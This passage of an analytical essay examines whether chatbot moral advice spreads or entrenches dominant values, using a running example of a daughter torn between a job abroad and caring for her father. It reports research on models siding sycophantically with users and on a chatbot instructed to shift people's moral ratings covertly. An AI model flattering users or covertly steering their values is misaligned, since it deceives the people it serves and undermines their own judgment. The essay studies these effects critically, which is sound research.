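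On the audit's figures, the advice was about two thirds of a point more individualist than people in the United States and Germany, although the audit describes it as Western. If those figures are roughly right, the advice doesn't express the majority values of Western countries either. It might express the values of well-educated professionals in those countries, who have a good deal of power, but that is a guess, because none of these four studies compares models with powerful and less powerful groups within a country. The audit mainly supports a claim about the models' default values. With sound survey figures, the same design could test how far those defaults differ from majority values in each country.

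Models look too individualist in this audit but too reluctant to recommend leaving in van Nuenen's study, partly because the two studies compare them with different groups. A model can give more individualist answers than the average Nigerian and still be less likely than a Reddit forum to recommend divorce. The replies may also favour autonomy by stressing personal choice, which one of the audit's judges scored separately at about 4.6 out of 5 on average. A reply such as "only you can decide what you owe your father" would score highly on this without telling Joan to go. Chen and colleagues' models couldn't give such a reply because they had to pick an option.

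"It's up to you" isn't neutral to Joan's father, who thinks that the family should decide this together and that Joan's wishes are only one of the things to consider.

### Whether models agree with one another

Different chatbots may express different values, so it may be a mistake to treat AI advice as having a single set. Van Nuenen reports that Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) found low agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas, although each model was consistent in its own approach. Two people with Joan's problem could get opposite verdicts because they used different apps.

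In the newer study, the four models also sorted each post by the kind of problem it described, and all four agreed on only 17.8% of posts. Some disagreement was inevitable with 70 categories, but it could matter a great deal. One post came from a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups, whose boyfriend insisted that she spend every weekend with his family. GPT-4.1-nano classed this as a violation of her boundaries. The other three chose milder descriptions, such as family conflict or unequal effort.

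*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, found more similarity. Six models from the United States, France and China rated how wrong the behaviour was in 90 short descriptions of bad behaviour, and each model rated every description five times. The models' overall patterns of ratings were mostly alike. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated unfairness worst, at 2.86 on average, and disloyalty least bad, at 1.50. The descriptions of disloyalty may have been milder, so the lower score doesn't show that models undervalue loyalty. The similar patterns do suggest that models from different countries can have similar priorities.

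These findings are compatible. Suppose two models each tell 70 out of 100 people in Joan's position to go. If each model's choices are independent of the other's, on average they will give the same advice to 58 people and opposite advice to the other 42. Their individual verdicts would often differ even though their averages were identical. Low agreement is therefore good evidence that users of different chatbots don't all get the same verdict. But the chatbots may still lean the same way overall, as the three models in Chen and colleagues' study did when they favoured growth over connection.

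### Siding with the user

Sycophancy, or siding with the user, is another reason to doubt that AI advice expresses dominant values. According to van Nuenen, a test called ELEPHANT (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to protect users' self-image and to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. Russo and colleagues rewrote their dilemmas in more neutral terms, partly because models tend to side with the narrator even when most people criticize what the narrator did.

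A sycophantic chatbot might tell Joan that her ambitions matter and that she shouldn't let anyone make her feel guilty. If her father described the same quarrel, it might tell him that he is right to expect some loyalty after all he has done. It would be repeating each user's own values, without favouring those of the majority or the powerful.

That is only partly reassuring. If a user already holds the values of the powerful, a chatbot that agrees with her will reproduce those values even if it has none of its own. A chatbot may also favor what a user wants over what she values. Joan wants the job but suspects that she ought to stay, so pleasing her could mean talking her out of her scruples.

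Sycophancy also makes the cross-cultural audit harder to interpret. In most of its dilemmas, the narrator's wishes conflict with her family's. She wants to keep her career, or she feels nothing for the man her family has chosen. Advice that merely took her side would count as individualist. To distinguish sycophancy from individualism, researchers could have the father or the husband tell the same story. If the models then favoured the family, they were siding with the narrator in the original version, but if they still favoured the daughter or wife, individualism would be the better explanation. The dilemma about the manager is some evidence that sycophancy doesn't fully explain the models' advice, because they still tended to advise caution even though the narrator is certain that the manager is wrong.

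A chatbot can side with a user only if her message suggests which side she favors. A user who has made up her mind usually gives plenty of hints, but one who is torn and describes both options fairly gives very few, so the model's default values probably have more influence on the reply she gets. If so, the defaults matter most for people like Joan, who also have the most reason to ask for advice.

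### Joan's question in China and Germany

Suppose Lin in China and Anna in Germany each ask Joan's question. The World Values Survey asked people in both countries whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents (wording as quoted in *Family policy from a global perspective*). The table shows the answers of 3,036 people in China and 1,528 in Germany. The percentages come from raw counts, so they may not represent either population exactly. The table also shows average scores from Jeripity Venkata's audit, which cover all ten dilemmas because the audit doesn't report scores for this one by country.

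| | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that children have this duty | 98% | 48% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 1% | 15% |
| Disagree | 1% | 36% |
| Advice score, local language, country not stated | 3.95 | 4.10 |
| Advice score, local language, country stated | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| Advice score, English, country stated | 3.50 | 4.40 |

If Lin and Anna both get the answer Joan got, that going isn't wrong as long as they arrange care first, that answer needn't contradict the majority in either country. Some of the 98% in China may think paying a good carer fulfils the duty, and others may think a child has to provide the care herself, but the survey question doesn't distinguish between them.

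Now suppose that the chatbot drops the condition and says that their fathers' care isn't their responsibility. That would contradict nearly everyone surveyed in China. It would also contradict 57% of the people in Germany who took a side in the World Values Survey, who said that children do have this duty. The reply would express the model's default values, which the majority in neither country shares. The opposite reply would match the majority in both countries, but it would treat the question as settled when people in Germany are divided, and Anna might be one of the many who disagree.

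Lin can change the advice by saying where she is from. On average, naming the user's country made replies to questions in Chinese about half a point less individualist. The change helps Lin if she shares her compatriots' view of what children owe their parents. If she doesn't, her nationality may lead the chatbot to give her the majority's values, or a stereotype of them, as it seems to have done with Japanese users.

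It is harder to say whether either reply would express the values of powerful groups, because that would require breaking down the survey answers by income, education or occupation. In China, 98% agree that the duty exists, which leaves little room for the powerful to differ on that point, though they may well differ about whether money can fulfil it. Opinion in Germany is more divided. If well-paid Germans mostly reject the duty and poorer Germans mostly accept it, a chatbot that tells Anna to put her career first is expressing the values of the more powerful group. The reverse would be true if it is mostly poorer Germans who reject the duty and well-paid Germans who accept it.

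## Whether shared reliance on AI advice entrenches those values

If a chatbot tells Anna to put her career first, it expresses a value to one person. For AI advice to entrench dominant values across a society, making them more widespread or harder to revise, five things have to be true:

- many people take moral advice from a few systems;
- the advice leans towards the values of powerful groups;
- it changes what people believe;
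- the change lasts;
- dissent or later correction becomes weaker.

If each of these had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. They probably aren't independent, since people who hear no dissent may hold on to a new belief for longer. Still, good evidence for two or three of them isn't enough to show that all five are true.

The evidence is clearest that many people use the same few AI systems. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and over 150 million for ByteDance's Doubao. Most of them probably don't ask for moral advice in a given week, but if one in a hundred ChatGPT users did, that would be nine million people. Good evidence also shows that people often shift towards AI advice just after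 reading it. The evidence is more mixed on whether that advice reflects dominant values, because models share some leanings but researchers have hardly compared those leanings with the values of powerful groups.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a possible "monoculture of advice". If much of a population consults similar AI systems, people's decisions could become more alike than their values are. In controlled studies of other tasks, generative AI has improved individuals' work but made it less varied from person to person. Moral advice might involve a similar trade-off, and a simple voting example shows how large it could be.

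### 1,001 judges and one adviser

Suppose 1,001 people vote on a moral question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each person is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, about 601 vote correctly. The majority is wrong only if at least 501 people make a mistake, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. This is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem.

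Now suppose everyone follows an AI that is right 80% of the time. Each person does better than before, but the majority does much worse. The 1,001 votes are copies of one judgment, so the majority is wrong whenever the AI is, which is one time in five.

The majority can lose most of its advantage long before everyone defers. If a share *d* of the people defer and the AI is wrong, the share who can be expected to vote correctly is

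0.6 × (1 − *d*)

This falls below a half once *d* is more than one sixth, or 167 people.

| People who defer | How often the average person is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | Almost always |
| 100 | 62% | 99.9% |
| 167 | 63% | 90% |
| 200 | 64% | 82% |
| 1,001 | 80% | 80% |

The threshold depends on how often people are right, not on how often the AI is. If each person were right 70% of the time, the threshold would be two sevenths. A more accurate AI would make fewer mistakes, but above the threshold the majority would still tend to repeat them.

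Each person who defers in this example improves her own chance of being right, so Enoch's argument from moral risk seems to support her decision to defer. But together they make the group's verdict less reliable. This gives some support to Fileva's claim that a community needs everyone's moral judgment, at least on questions it decides together.

The example assumes that everyone is equally good at judging, that everyone who defers uses the same AI, and that nobody discusses the question before voting. Its most important assumption is that people's mistakes are unrelated. This is false, because people in the same society often learn their moral views from the same schools, religions and newspapers.

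Suppose instead that people share some prejudices. On 75 questions out of 100, each person has a 70% chance of being right, but on the other 25, a shared prejudice lowers that chance to 30%. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right on only about 75 questions, because it almost always gets the other 25 wrong. If everyone followed the AI, the majority would be right on 80, so deference would improve the group's record as well as each person's.

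Deferring to the AI would still eliminate dissent. On each of the 25 questions that the majority used to get wrong, about 300 people held the right view and could argue for it. When everyone follows the AI, nobody holds the right view on the 20 questions it gets wrong. Those 20 might all be among the original 25, since the AI learned from text written by people with these prejudices. In that case, the group would have corrected five of its old mistakes, but nobody would be left to object to the other 20.

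That loss of dissent could entrench a correlated error, but only if it lasted. If people forgot the AI's verdict within a week and went back to their own views, the 300 dissenters would disagree again.

### How long the changes last

Three recent experiments looked at what remained after people had stopped talking to a chatbot. They gave their chatbots very different instructions.

Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to change people's moral ratings without revealing that aim. They recruited 54 people through the University of Hong Kong and analysed the data from 53. Each person rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants discussed four of the events with the chatbot for five minutes each. It argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. After rating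 each of the other four events, participants chatted with a neutral version about topics such as cats and dogs.

Forty-seven people rated the events again after 14 to 16 days. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately and was 6.8 at the follow-up. When it had argued for strictness, as it had with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 immediately and was 4.7 at the follow-up.

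These figures probably overstate the lasting effect. When people rate something a second time, high ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, and the chatbot pushed ratings in the same directions. To check for this, Teng and colleagues compared the discussed events with neutral-chat events that had started with similar ratings. Only the discussed events' ratings changed during the session, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings of the neutral-chat events fell too, while those of the discussed events held steady. Teng and colleagues see this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two sets narrowed. A better test would compare the total change from first rating to last in both sets.

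The paper also says the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but ratings at the follow-up didn't differ significantly from those just after the conversation. The chatbot had no reliable lasting effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved. So the experiment is some evidence of lasting changes in particular judgments, but weaker evidence of changes in people's basic values.

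Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, programmed one version of GPT-4o to follow utilitarian principles and another to follow deontological principles, which forbid certain acts even when they would do more good than harm. Participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that.

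A method called process dissociation gives each person separate scores for deontological and utilitarian inclinations. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone produces the best overall outcome, and in the other ten it doesn't. If *R*<sub>1</sub> is the share of harmful acts a person rejects in the first ten and *R*<sub>2</sub> is the share she rejects in the other ten, the scores are

utilitarian: *U* = *R*<sub>2</sub> − *R*<sub>1</sub>

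deontological: *D* = *R*<sub>1</sub> / (1 − *U*)

If someone rejects harm in nine of the ten cases where it does less good, and in five of the ten where it does the most good, her utilitarian score is 0.4 and her deontological score is about 0.83. The two scores can change separately, so she could come to care more about outcomes without caring less about rules.

Among the 124 people in the final sample, each chatbot raised the matching moral inclination, deontological or utilitarian, by about one standard deviation. Two weeks later, about 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift remained. This is better evidence than Teng and colleagues' because the study randomly assigned people to chatbots and the two groups moved apart, which a general drift towards the middle can't explain. But participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered and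 repeated their earlier answers.

In a second experiment, with 274 Americans, Lyu and colleagues tested for effects on political opinions. After the dilemmas, participants said whether they would support and vote for 11 hypothetical new policies, from legalising euthanasia to restricting guns. In a statistical analysis, stronger deontological inclinations accounted for lower voting intentions on all 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no such indirect effect on any of them. Participants gave these opinions in the same session and made no real decisions, so the experiment doesn't show a lasting effect on politics.

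Making people warier of every new policy could still help preserve existing arrangements, whoever benefits from them. But Lyu and colleagues described all 11 policies as new, and many involved killing or compulsion. Researchers could test whether people were objecting to change itself by describing some of the policies as existing laws that the government might repeal.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied something closer to ordinary use, with newer models. They told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any values. Their 200 American participants wrote advice about three real dilemmas, including one about a better-paid job in another city, and completed a questionnaire about their own values after each. Most participants discussed the second dilemma with a chatbot, while a comparison group read a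 fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

All three chatbots moved people towards "personal focus" values, which include achievement and independence, and away from tradition and concern for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point questionnaire scale, relative to the comparison group, mainly because people gave more weight to success and power. After the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the groups no longer differed detectably.

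| | What the chatbot's instructions were | What people answered later | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Shift the user's ratings covertly | The same events, after about two weeks | Some change |
| Lyu and colleagues | Follow one moral theory | The same dilemmas, after two weeks | Most of the change |
| Rahman and colleagues | Help the user think, without recommending anything | A new dilemma, in the same session | No detectable change |

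The experiments differ in more than whether the chatbot tried to persuade, so they don't show that change lasts only when it does. A person may easily remember what she decided about a particular manager, while a new dilemma can change which values are on her mind. Participants also had 20 discussions in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, but one in Rahman and colleagues'.

Joan's chatbot falls between these cases, because nobody told it to change her values but it gave her a verdict. None of the three experiments tested how long the effects of such advice last.

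A temporary shift could also matter if it came when someone was making a decision with lasting effects. Joan might give her career extra weight for only an hour, but if she signs the contract in that hour, she may live abroad for years. If thousands of people make similar choices, their neighbours may come to see moving away from frail parents as normal. This is speculation, but values could spread this way even if the people who asked for advice did not change lastingly themselves.

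### Whether people become more alike

People can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike, because the differences between them can stay the same. Rahman and colleagues found that chatbots moved people's priorities towards personal focus, but detected no convergence in which values people ranked highest or in the advice people wrote. People's advice did borrow words and ideas from their own conversations with the chatbots, which differed from person to person.

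They did find that, by the last task, people who had used a chatbot differed less from one another in how sharply they ranked some values above others. Relative to the comparison group, this variation shrank by about 39% of its original size. That might mean fewer people had very strong priorities, but it doesn't mean they shared the same ones.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review broader evidence that AI makes people's writing more uniform. They argue that predicting the next word favours phrasing and ideas that are common in the training text, and that these reflect English-speaking, richer countries and socially advantaged people. They also report that writing style has been growing less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing.

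They also describe a study in which AI-written college application essays resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less. This comes closer to evidence about dominant values in the strict sense than most studies of AI advice do, because it compares the models' text with the writing of richer and poorer people. But an essay can sound like an affluent applicant's without expressing affluent people's moral views. Two people can write in the same style and defend opposite views about what children owe their parents. So evidence about style makes what Chen and colleagues, among others, call value homogenisation more plausible but can't establish it.

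### Feedback through training data

AI models influence people, and developers train new models on what people write and prefer. So advice from one model could change the data the next model learns from. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could lock a population into false beliefs.

Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In every round, each user receives new evidence that is noisy but correct on average. The AI combines the users' beliefs and tells them the result, and they combine it with their own evidence. The users think the AI is an independent source, though it is partly repeating what they told it. They therefore count their own beliefs twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs, and the process repeats.

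What happens next depends on how much the AI trusts each user (λ<sub>1</sub>) and how much each user trusts the AI (λ<sub>2</sub>). A belief that travels from the users to the AI and back has its weight multiplied by

(*N* − 1) × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub>

If the multiplier is no more than 1, the users eventually reach the truth. If it is more than 1, they settle on a false answer and grow ever more confident in it, because new evidence arrives at a steady rate while the echo grows exponentially, so early errors eventually outweigh any later correction. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 in each direction, the multiplier is 1. If trust rises to 0.2 both ways, the multiplier is 4.

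This describes how later correction could weaken, but it doesn't show that a chatbot with millions of users has already passed the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows. In their model, users never talk to one another or learn that the AI is repeating them, and the AI has no outside source of knowledge. The loop could be weaker in real life for any of these reasons.

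The equation locks in whatever answer the early evidence happened to suggest, whether or not that answer favours the powerful. Dominant values would have an advantage only if they were overrepresented at the start, as they may be in training text, or if powerful people had more influence on the loop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explores something like the second possibility in a theoretical model where influence passes from institutions to users, from users to AI, and back to institutions. In the model, when a few people have far more connections than everyone else, their fixed values spread disproportionately to the rest.

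Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 artificial people, each played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. Each began with an opinion on a controversial topic, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" that they believed was an expert but that only summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged on a view near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can produce convergence, but the simulation's design made that fairly likely. The same model played everyone, the researchers told the artificial people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence was introduced.

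Their real-world evidence comes from a year of conversations in WildChat. They identified concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages and measured how varied these were. On their main measure, variety began to fall faster after each of the three switches they could test to a new version of GPT. Over the whole year, it fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

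The lock-in hypothesis predicts the declines after new versions, but they could have other causes, such as people using a new version for different tasks. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, all six of their measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the declines occurred. The messages also show which moral topics people mentioned, not what they believed, so a thousand users who all wrote about abortion might disagree completely about it.

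### How AI advice could weaken dominant values

One of several reasons to doubt that AI advice entrenches dominant values overall is that different systems often give different verdicts. Suppose three systems each advise a third of the 1,001 people, each system is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is then right whenever at least two of the systems are, which is about 90% of the time. That is worse than 1,001 independent people would do, but better than relying on a single system.

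This advantage disappears if the systems make the same mistakes. Having many chatbots on the market is therefore less reassuring if their developers use similar training data and methods. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, chatbots from three companies moved people's priorities in almost the same direction.

A chatbot that adapts to each user wouldn't push everyone towards one set of values, but Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula suggests, though, that personalisation would make lock-in harder. With one user and her own AI, the product of the two trust levels must exceed 1, so at least one of them has to trust the other's beliefs more than its own. If lock-in did occur, each person would become stuck with her own values, so dominant values would be entrenched only in people who already hold them.

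AI advice can also expose people to values that their surroundings suppress. Suppose 90% of people in a village, and 20% in a distant city, think that a wife should do as her husband says. A chatbot tells people in both places that she doesn't have to. Agreement with the traditional view falls to 60% in the village and stays at 20% in the city. The chance that two randomly chosen villagers disagree rises from 18% to 48%, but the gap between the village and the city shrinks from 70 percentage points to 40.

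In this example, the chatbot weakens the village's dominant values, which increases diversity within the village but makes the two places more alike. A village woman who had never heard anyone question the traditional view may be very glad of the advice, even if a large foreign company chose the chatbot's defaults.

There is some evidence that chatbots can loosen firmly held beliefs. Teng and colleagues mention an experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But those people presumably moved towards a more widely held view, and it's unclear whether a chatbot would challenge conventional opinions as readily.

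A shared source of moral advice can be easier to correct than a shared upbringing, because a developer can fix a model's advice for everyone at once. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, which is less likely if everyone who might have objected now agrees with the model.

### A study of the whole chain

Evidence for the five conditions varies a good deal, and a long-term study would need to measure each of them in the same population:

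| Condition | What the evidence supports so far | What the study should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Many people rely on a few systems | Shown for general use, less clear for moral advice | Which systems people ask about moral questions, and how often |
| Advice leans towards the values of the powerful | Some leanings shown, but the link to powerful groups inferred | How the advice compares with the views of richer and poorer people |
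| Advice changes beliefs | Shown for answers given soon after advice | Private answers to new dilemmas, and real choices |
| The change lasts | Shown for about two weeks with chatbots designed to lean one way | The same people's views over several years |
| Dissent or correction weakens | Inferred from theory, simulations and indirect data | Whether people voice minority views and respond to counterarguments |

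Researchers can't easily keep people away from AI for years, but they could randomly vary the advice people receive. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could run such experiments on their own chatbots, or that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. One group could get a model's usual advice, another advice with the opposite leaning, and a third advice from several models.

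Assigning whole communities would be better than assigning individuals, because people talk to their neighbours and may pass on a view they got from a chatbot. But it would require more people. If researchers assigned individuals, they would need about 4,400 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points on an evenly divided question. If they assigned communities of 50 people whose answers were even slightly more alike than strangers' (a correlation of 0.02), they would need nearly twice as many.

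Participants would have to know that the researchers might vary the moral leanings of the advice. Otherwise the study would itself be what Lyu and colleagues call covert "moral engineering". Telling them might make them more sceptical than ordinary users, so the study could underestimate the effect.

Halfway through, the researchers could reverse which way the advice leaned for some communities and give every community the same strong arguments against its current views. If people's opinions quickly followed the new advice, their earlier agreement had depended on the chatbot and wasn't entrenched. If they kept their old opinions and had become harder to persuade than people in the other groups, the advice had entrenched those opinions. To conclude that it had entrenched dominant values, the researchers would also have to show that powerful groups had favoured those opinions from the start.

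## Advice that gives reasons, several answers or the user's own values

Developers could change how chatbots give moral advice without waiting years for the results of such a study. Joan's chatbot gave her a verdict with one condition. It could instead have asked her questions, set out several defensible answers, worked from values she had entered beforehand, or declined to tell her what to do. Each design can be judged on whether it makes Joan less likely to take a moral claim on trust and whether it makes one set of values less likely to spread among everyone who asks. A design can do one without doing the other.

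### Questions and reasons

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) distinguishes two designs for an artificial moral adviser. An authority machine gives advice that users are meant to take on trust, while an inspiration machine helps them make up their own minds.

Their preferred inspiration machine is a Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed in 2020. It would supply relevant facts, ask users what they mean by their words, point out contradictions and biases, and suggest ways to carry out a decision. Its questions would include "Is this your last reason?" and "What about this other reason?" Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, developed the idea into a conversational program called SocrAI. If Joan asked such an assistant whether she should take the job, it might reply:

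> You say your father needs you at home. Do you mean that he needs care, or that he needs it from you? You've told me what he expects of you, but not what he expects of your brother. Would you think your brother was wrong to take this job? What would you do if you hired a carer who left after six months?

The best argument for this design is that it can work even if the assistant is unreliable. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai imagine a biologist, Sonja, whose colleague often jokes that she has messed up her statistics. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. She didn't need to believe him or even think he was serious. Similarly, Joan doesn't need to know how often a chatbot is right about morality to notice that she wouldn't blame her brother for going. So a Socratic assistant largely avoids the credentials problem, and Joan has some understanding of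 why she reached any conclusion she did.

The main problem is that Joan may treat the assistant as an authority anyway. A question can contain a verdict, as in Landes, Voinea and Uszkai's "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" The question about Joan's brother comes close to doing this. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai accept that the user's attitude matters as much as the form of the output, and that the right attitude is hard to produce. Users must take the assistant seriously enough to think hard about its questions, but not so seriously that they look for the expected answer. They must also be willing to do this work, although most people expect an assistant to save them effort.

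Adding reasons to a verdict does less to reduce deference than asking questions, because a person can take the reasons on trust too. Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, describe someone who is told that solidarity with fellow union members supports going on strike now. She knows the reason but doesn't see why it counts for so much here, so she will have to ask again when the situation changes. If the chatbot tells Joan that she may go because a carer can meet her father's needs, she may have two claims to take on trust instead of one. This fits the experiments in which adding good reasons made no detectable difference to how far people followed AI advice.

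Jones and Schroeter don't think it is always bad to accept reasons in this way. They describe a dean on a committee to appoint a philosopher. The philosophers explain why one candidate's work is the best, but the dean can't see it himself, so he threatens to block the appointment, believing he is being conscientious. Jones and Schroeter argue that in unequal societies, people in dominant positions tend to trust themselves too much, and may dismiss good reasons because they don't personally find them convincing. Defenders of Socratic advice seem to overlook that it carries this risk. If an assistant taught Joan's brother to accept only what he could see for himself, he might decide that the family treats its daughters fairly.

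Socratic advice does worse on the test about the spread of values. Somebody has to choose which questions to ask, and a chatbot that always asked about ambition and never about gratitude would push its users in one direction. The chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested were close to Socratic assistants, yet all three temporarily shifted people's priorities. The comparison group read considerations written by the same three models, so the shift seems to have come from the conversation rather than from reading AI-written text. People's opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far their priorities moved, so a user's impression of it may be a poor warning of its influence.

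Lara and Deckers also want their assistant to assess whether a user's judgment is ethically plausible. Volkman and Gabriels (2023) point out in *AI Moral Enhancement* that this assessment brings in moral content of its own. If millions of people used the same assistant, it would assess all their judgments against one view of what is plausible.

Some recent experiments have tested similar designs on users, but they don't answer the question about deference. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) compared two versions of an assistant that asks people questions about a personal decision, and measured how well participants thought it deepened their reflection. Those ratings are useful to a designer, but people can feel that they have reflected deeply and still adopt whatever view the questions suggested. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes group discussions in which AI agents played roles. Participants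 scored higher on ethical sensitivity afterwards, with larger gains in noticing ethical issues than in reasoning about consequences. These scores are closer to a measure of moral understanding, but comparing them before and after can't show how much of the gain came from the agents and how much from the discussion itself.

### Several answers, or answers in proportion

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect people's different values. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. A steerable model can answer from a chosen perspective, such as one based on the user's own values. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

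The word "Overton" comes from politics, where the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. For a question *x*, the window is

*W*(*x*) = {*y* : *y* is a reasonable answer to *x*}

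and the model should present all of *W*(*x*), either as a list or in one combined reply. Joan's reply might then be:

> Some think you should stay, because your father once cared for you, so now that he is frail you owe him your own care, and hiring someone can't replace it. Others think you owe him good care but not necessarily your own, so you may go once you have arranged it. Still others think you may go because parents can't expect their children to give up opportunities for them, though it would be kind to help.

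This reply contains more verdicts than the Socratic one, but Joan can't simply defer to the chatbot, because it doesn't choose between them. Sorensen and colleagues hope that such replies will encourage deliberation. That seems likely for someone who has time and wants to think. But Joan has been torn for weeks, and a list of opposing views may only describe how she already feels. She could ask the chatbot which view is best, but then she would again be asking it for a verdict. Or she could pick the view that lets her do what she wants and take comfort in knowing that many sensible people share it.

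Offering several answers seems to preserve a wider range of values than giving a single verdict, because people who ask the same question get the same list but can reach different conclusions. Developers can also build this fairly directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system had to combine several models representing different communities.

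Its main weakness is that someone must decide which answers are reasonable. One method Sorensen and colleagues suggest is to survey a population and set a minimum level of support. Suppose the minimum is 10%. The view that children have no duty to care for their parents had 36% support among the people surveyed in Germany, so Anna's reply would include it. It had only 1% support in China, so a window based on Lin's country would leave it out. A window that gave the two countries equal weight would include it, with support of nearly a fifth. Lin might be one of the few people in China who reject the duty, or she might just need to hear that some people do. Leaving the view out of her reply because it is unpopular in her country could entrench majority values.

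Setting the minimum too low creates the opposite problem, false balance. A view that almost nobody holds on good grounds would be presented as equal to well-supported ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that current models struggle with this. Reporting support would also give Joan a new way to defer. If she learned that 70% of people would go, she might go because most people would.

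The two tests most clearly give different results for a distributionally pluralistic chatbot, which gives answers in proportion to public opinion. Like the thousand aunts in the earlier example, it would tell some people in Joan's position to go and others to stay. People would still disagree even if everyone followed its advice. But each person would get only one verdict, and could take it on trust just as easily as before.

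This would make each person's advice less reliable. In the earlier example, 1,001 voters all followed one AI that was right 80% of the time. Suppose instead that each voter gets a separate answer drawn in proportion to public opinion, and that 60% of the public is right on each question. If everyone defers, the majority is almost always right again, but each person is right only 60% of the time. Joan would do no better than if she had asked a random stranger, and Enoch's reason for deferring would no longer apply. If the public shared a prejudice, the chatbot would reproduce that too.

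So it is probably a poor design for advice, even though it preserves disagreement well. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating or studying a population's views.

### The user's own values

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalised advice as a kind of steerable pluralism. Users of Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser could enter their moral criteria themselves, answer questions from which the adviser would work them out, or choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. The adviser would gather the relevant facts and rank the options by how well they met those criteria. Each verdict would have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". With a language model, the developer could put the values into the prompt. Russo and colleagues did this with a profile of 60 values, each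 weighted from 0 to 1, and told the model to base its moral judgments entirely on that profile.

Giubilini and Savulescu's examples show this design at its best. Someone who cares about the environment wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or what happens to the contents of the nearest bin. Someone who cares about animals wants to find a restaurant that serves only humanely raised meat. Both know what they value but lack information and time. Their deference is mostly impure, and few pessimists would object to it.

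Joan's problem is different, because she doesn't know how much her father's expectation should count. Suppose the adviser scores each option by how well it serves her family and her career:

- going: 0.3 for family, 0.9 for career;
- staying: 0.9 for family, 0.2 for career.

If *w* is the weight she gives to family and 1 − *w* the weight she gives to career, the adviser recommends going when

0.3*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*) > 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*)

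which is true when *w* is below about 0.54. After a call with the recruiter, Joan might set *w* at 0.5, and the adviser would tell her to go. After a visit to her father, she might set it at 0.6, and the adviser would tell her to stay. Both verdicts follow correctly from what she entered. But choosing *w* is the moral question she wanted help with, and the adviser has handed it back to her looking like a setting.

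Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object more generally that the proposal assumes people have stable values. They argue that people partly construct their values as they need them, in response to the situation and the available options, so Joan has no bias-free moment in which to enter her true values. People also change their minds after important experiences, and may follow outdated advice before they notice the change. This objection seems strong for close decisions like Joan's, but it matters less for the person with the cup, whose concern for the environment probably doesn't vary much from one bin to the next.

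Giubilini's later paper with Porsdam Mann and colleagues, *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), partly accepts this point. It acknowledges that values often change and that people often don't hold them explicitly. It proposes a model that infers a person's values from her past decisions and shows them to her to reflect on. That would make the adviser less of an authority, although Joan would need some way to check what it inferred.

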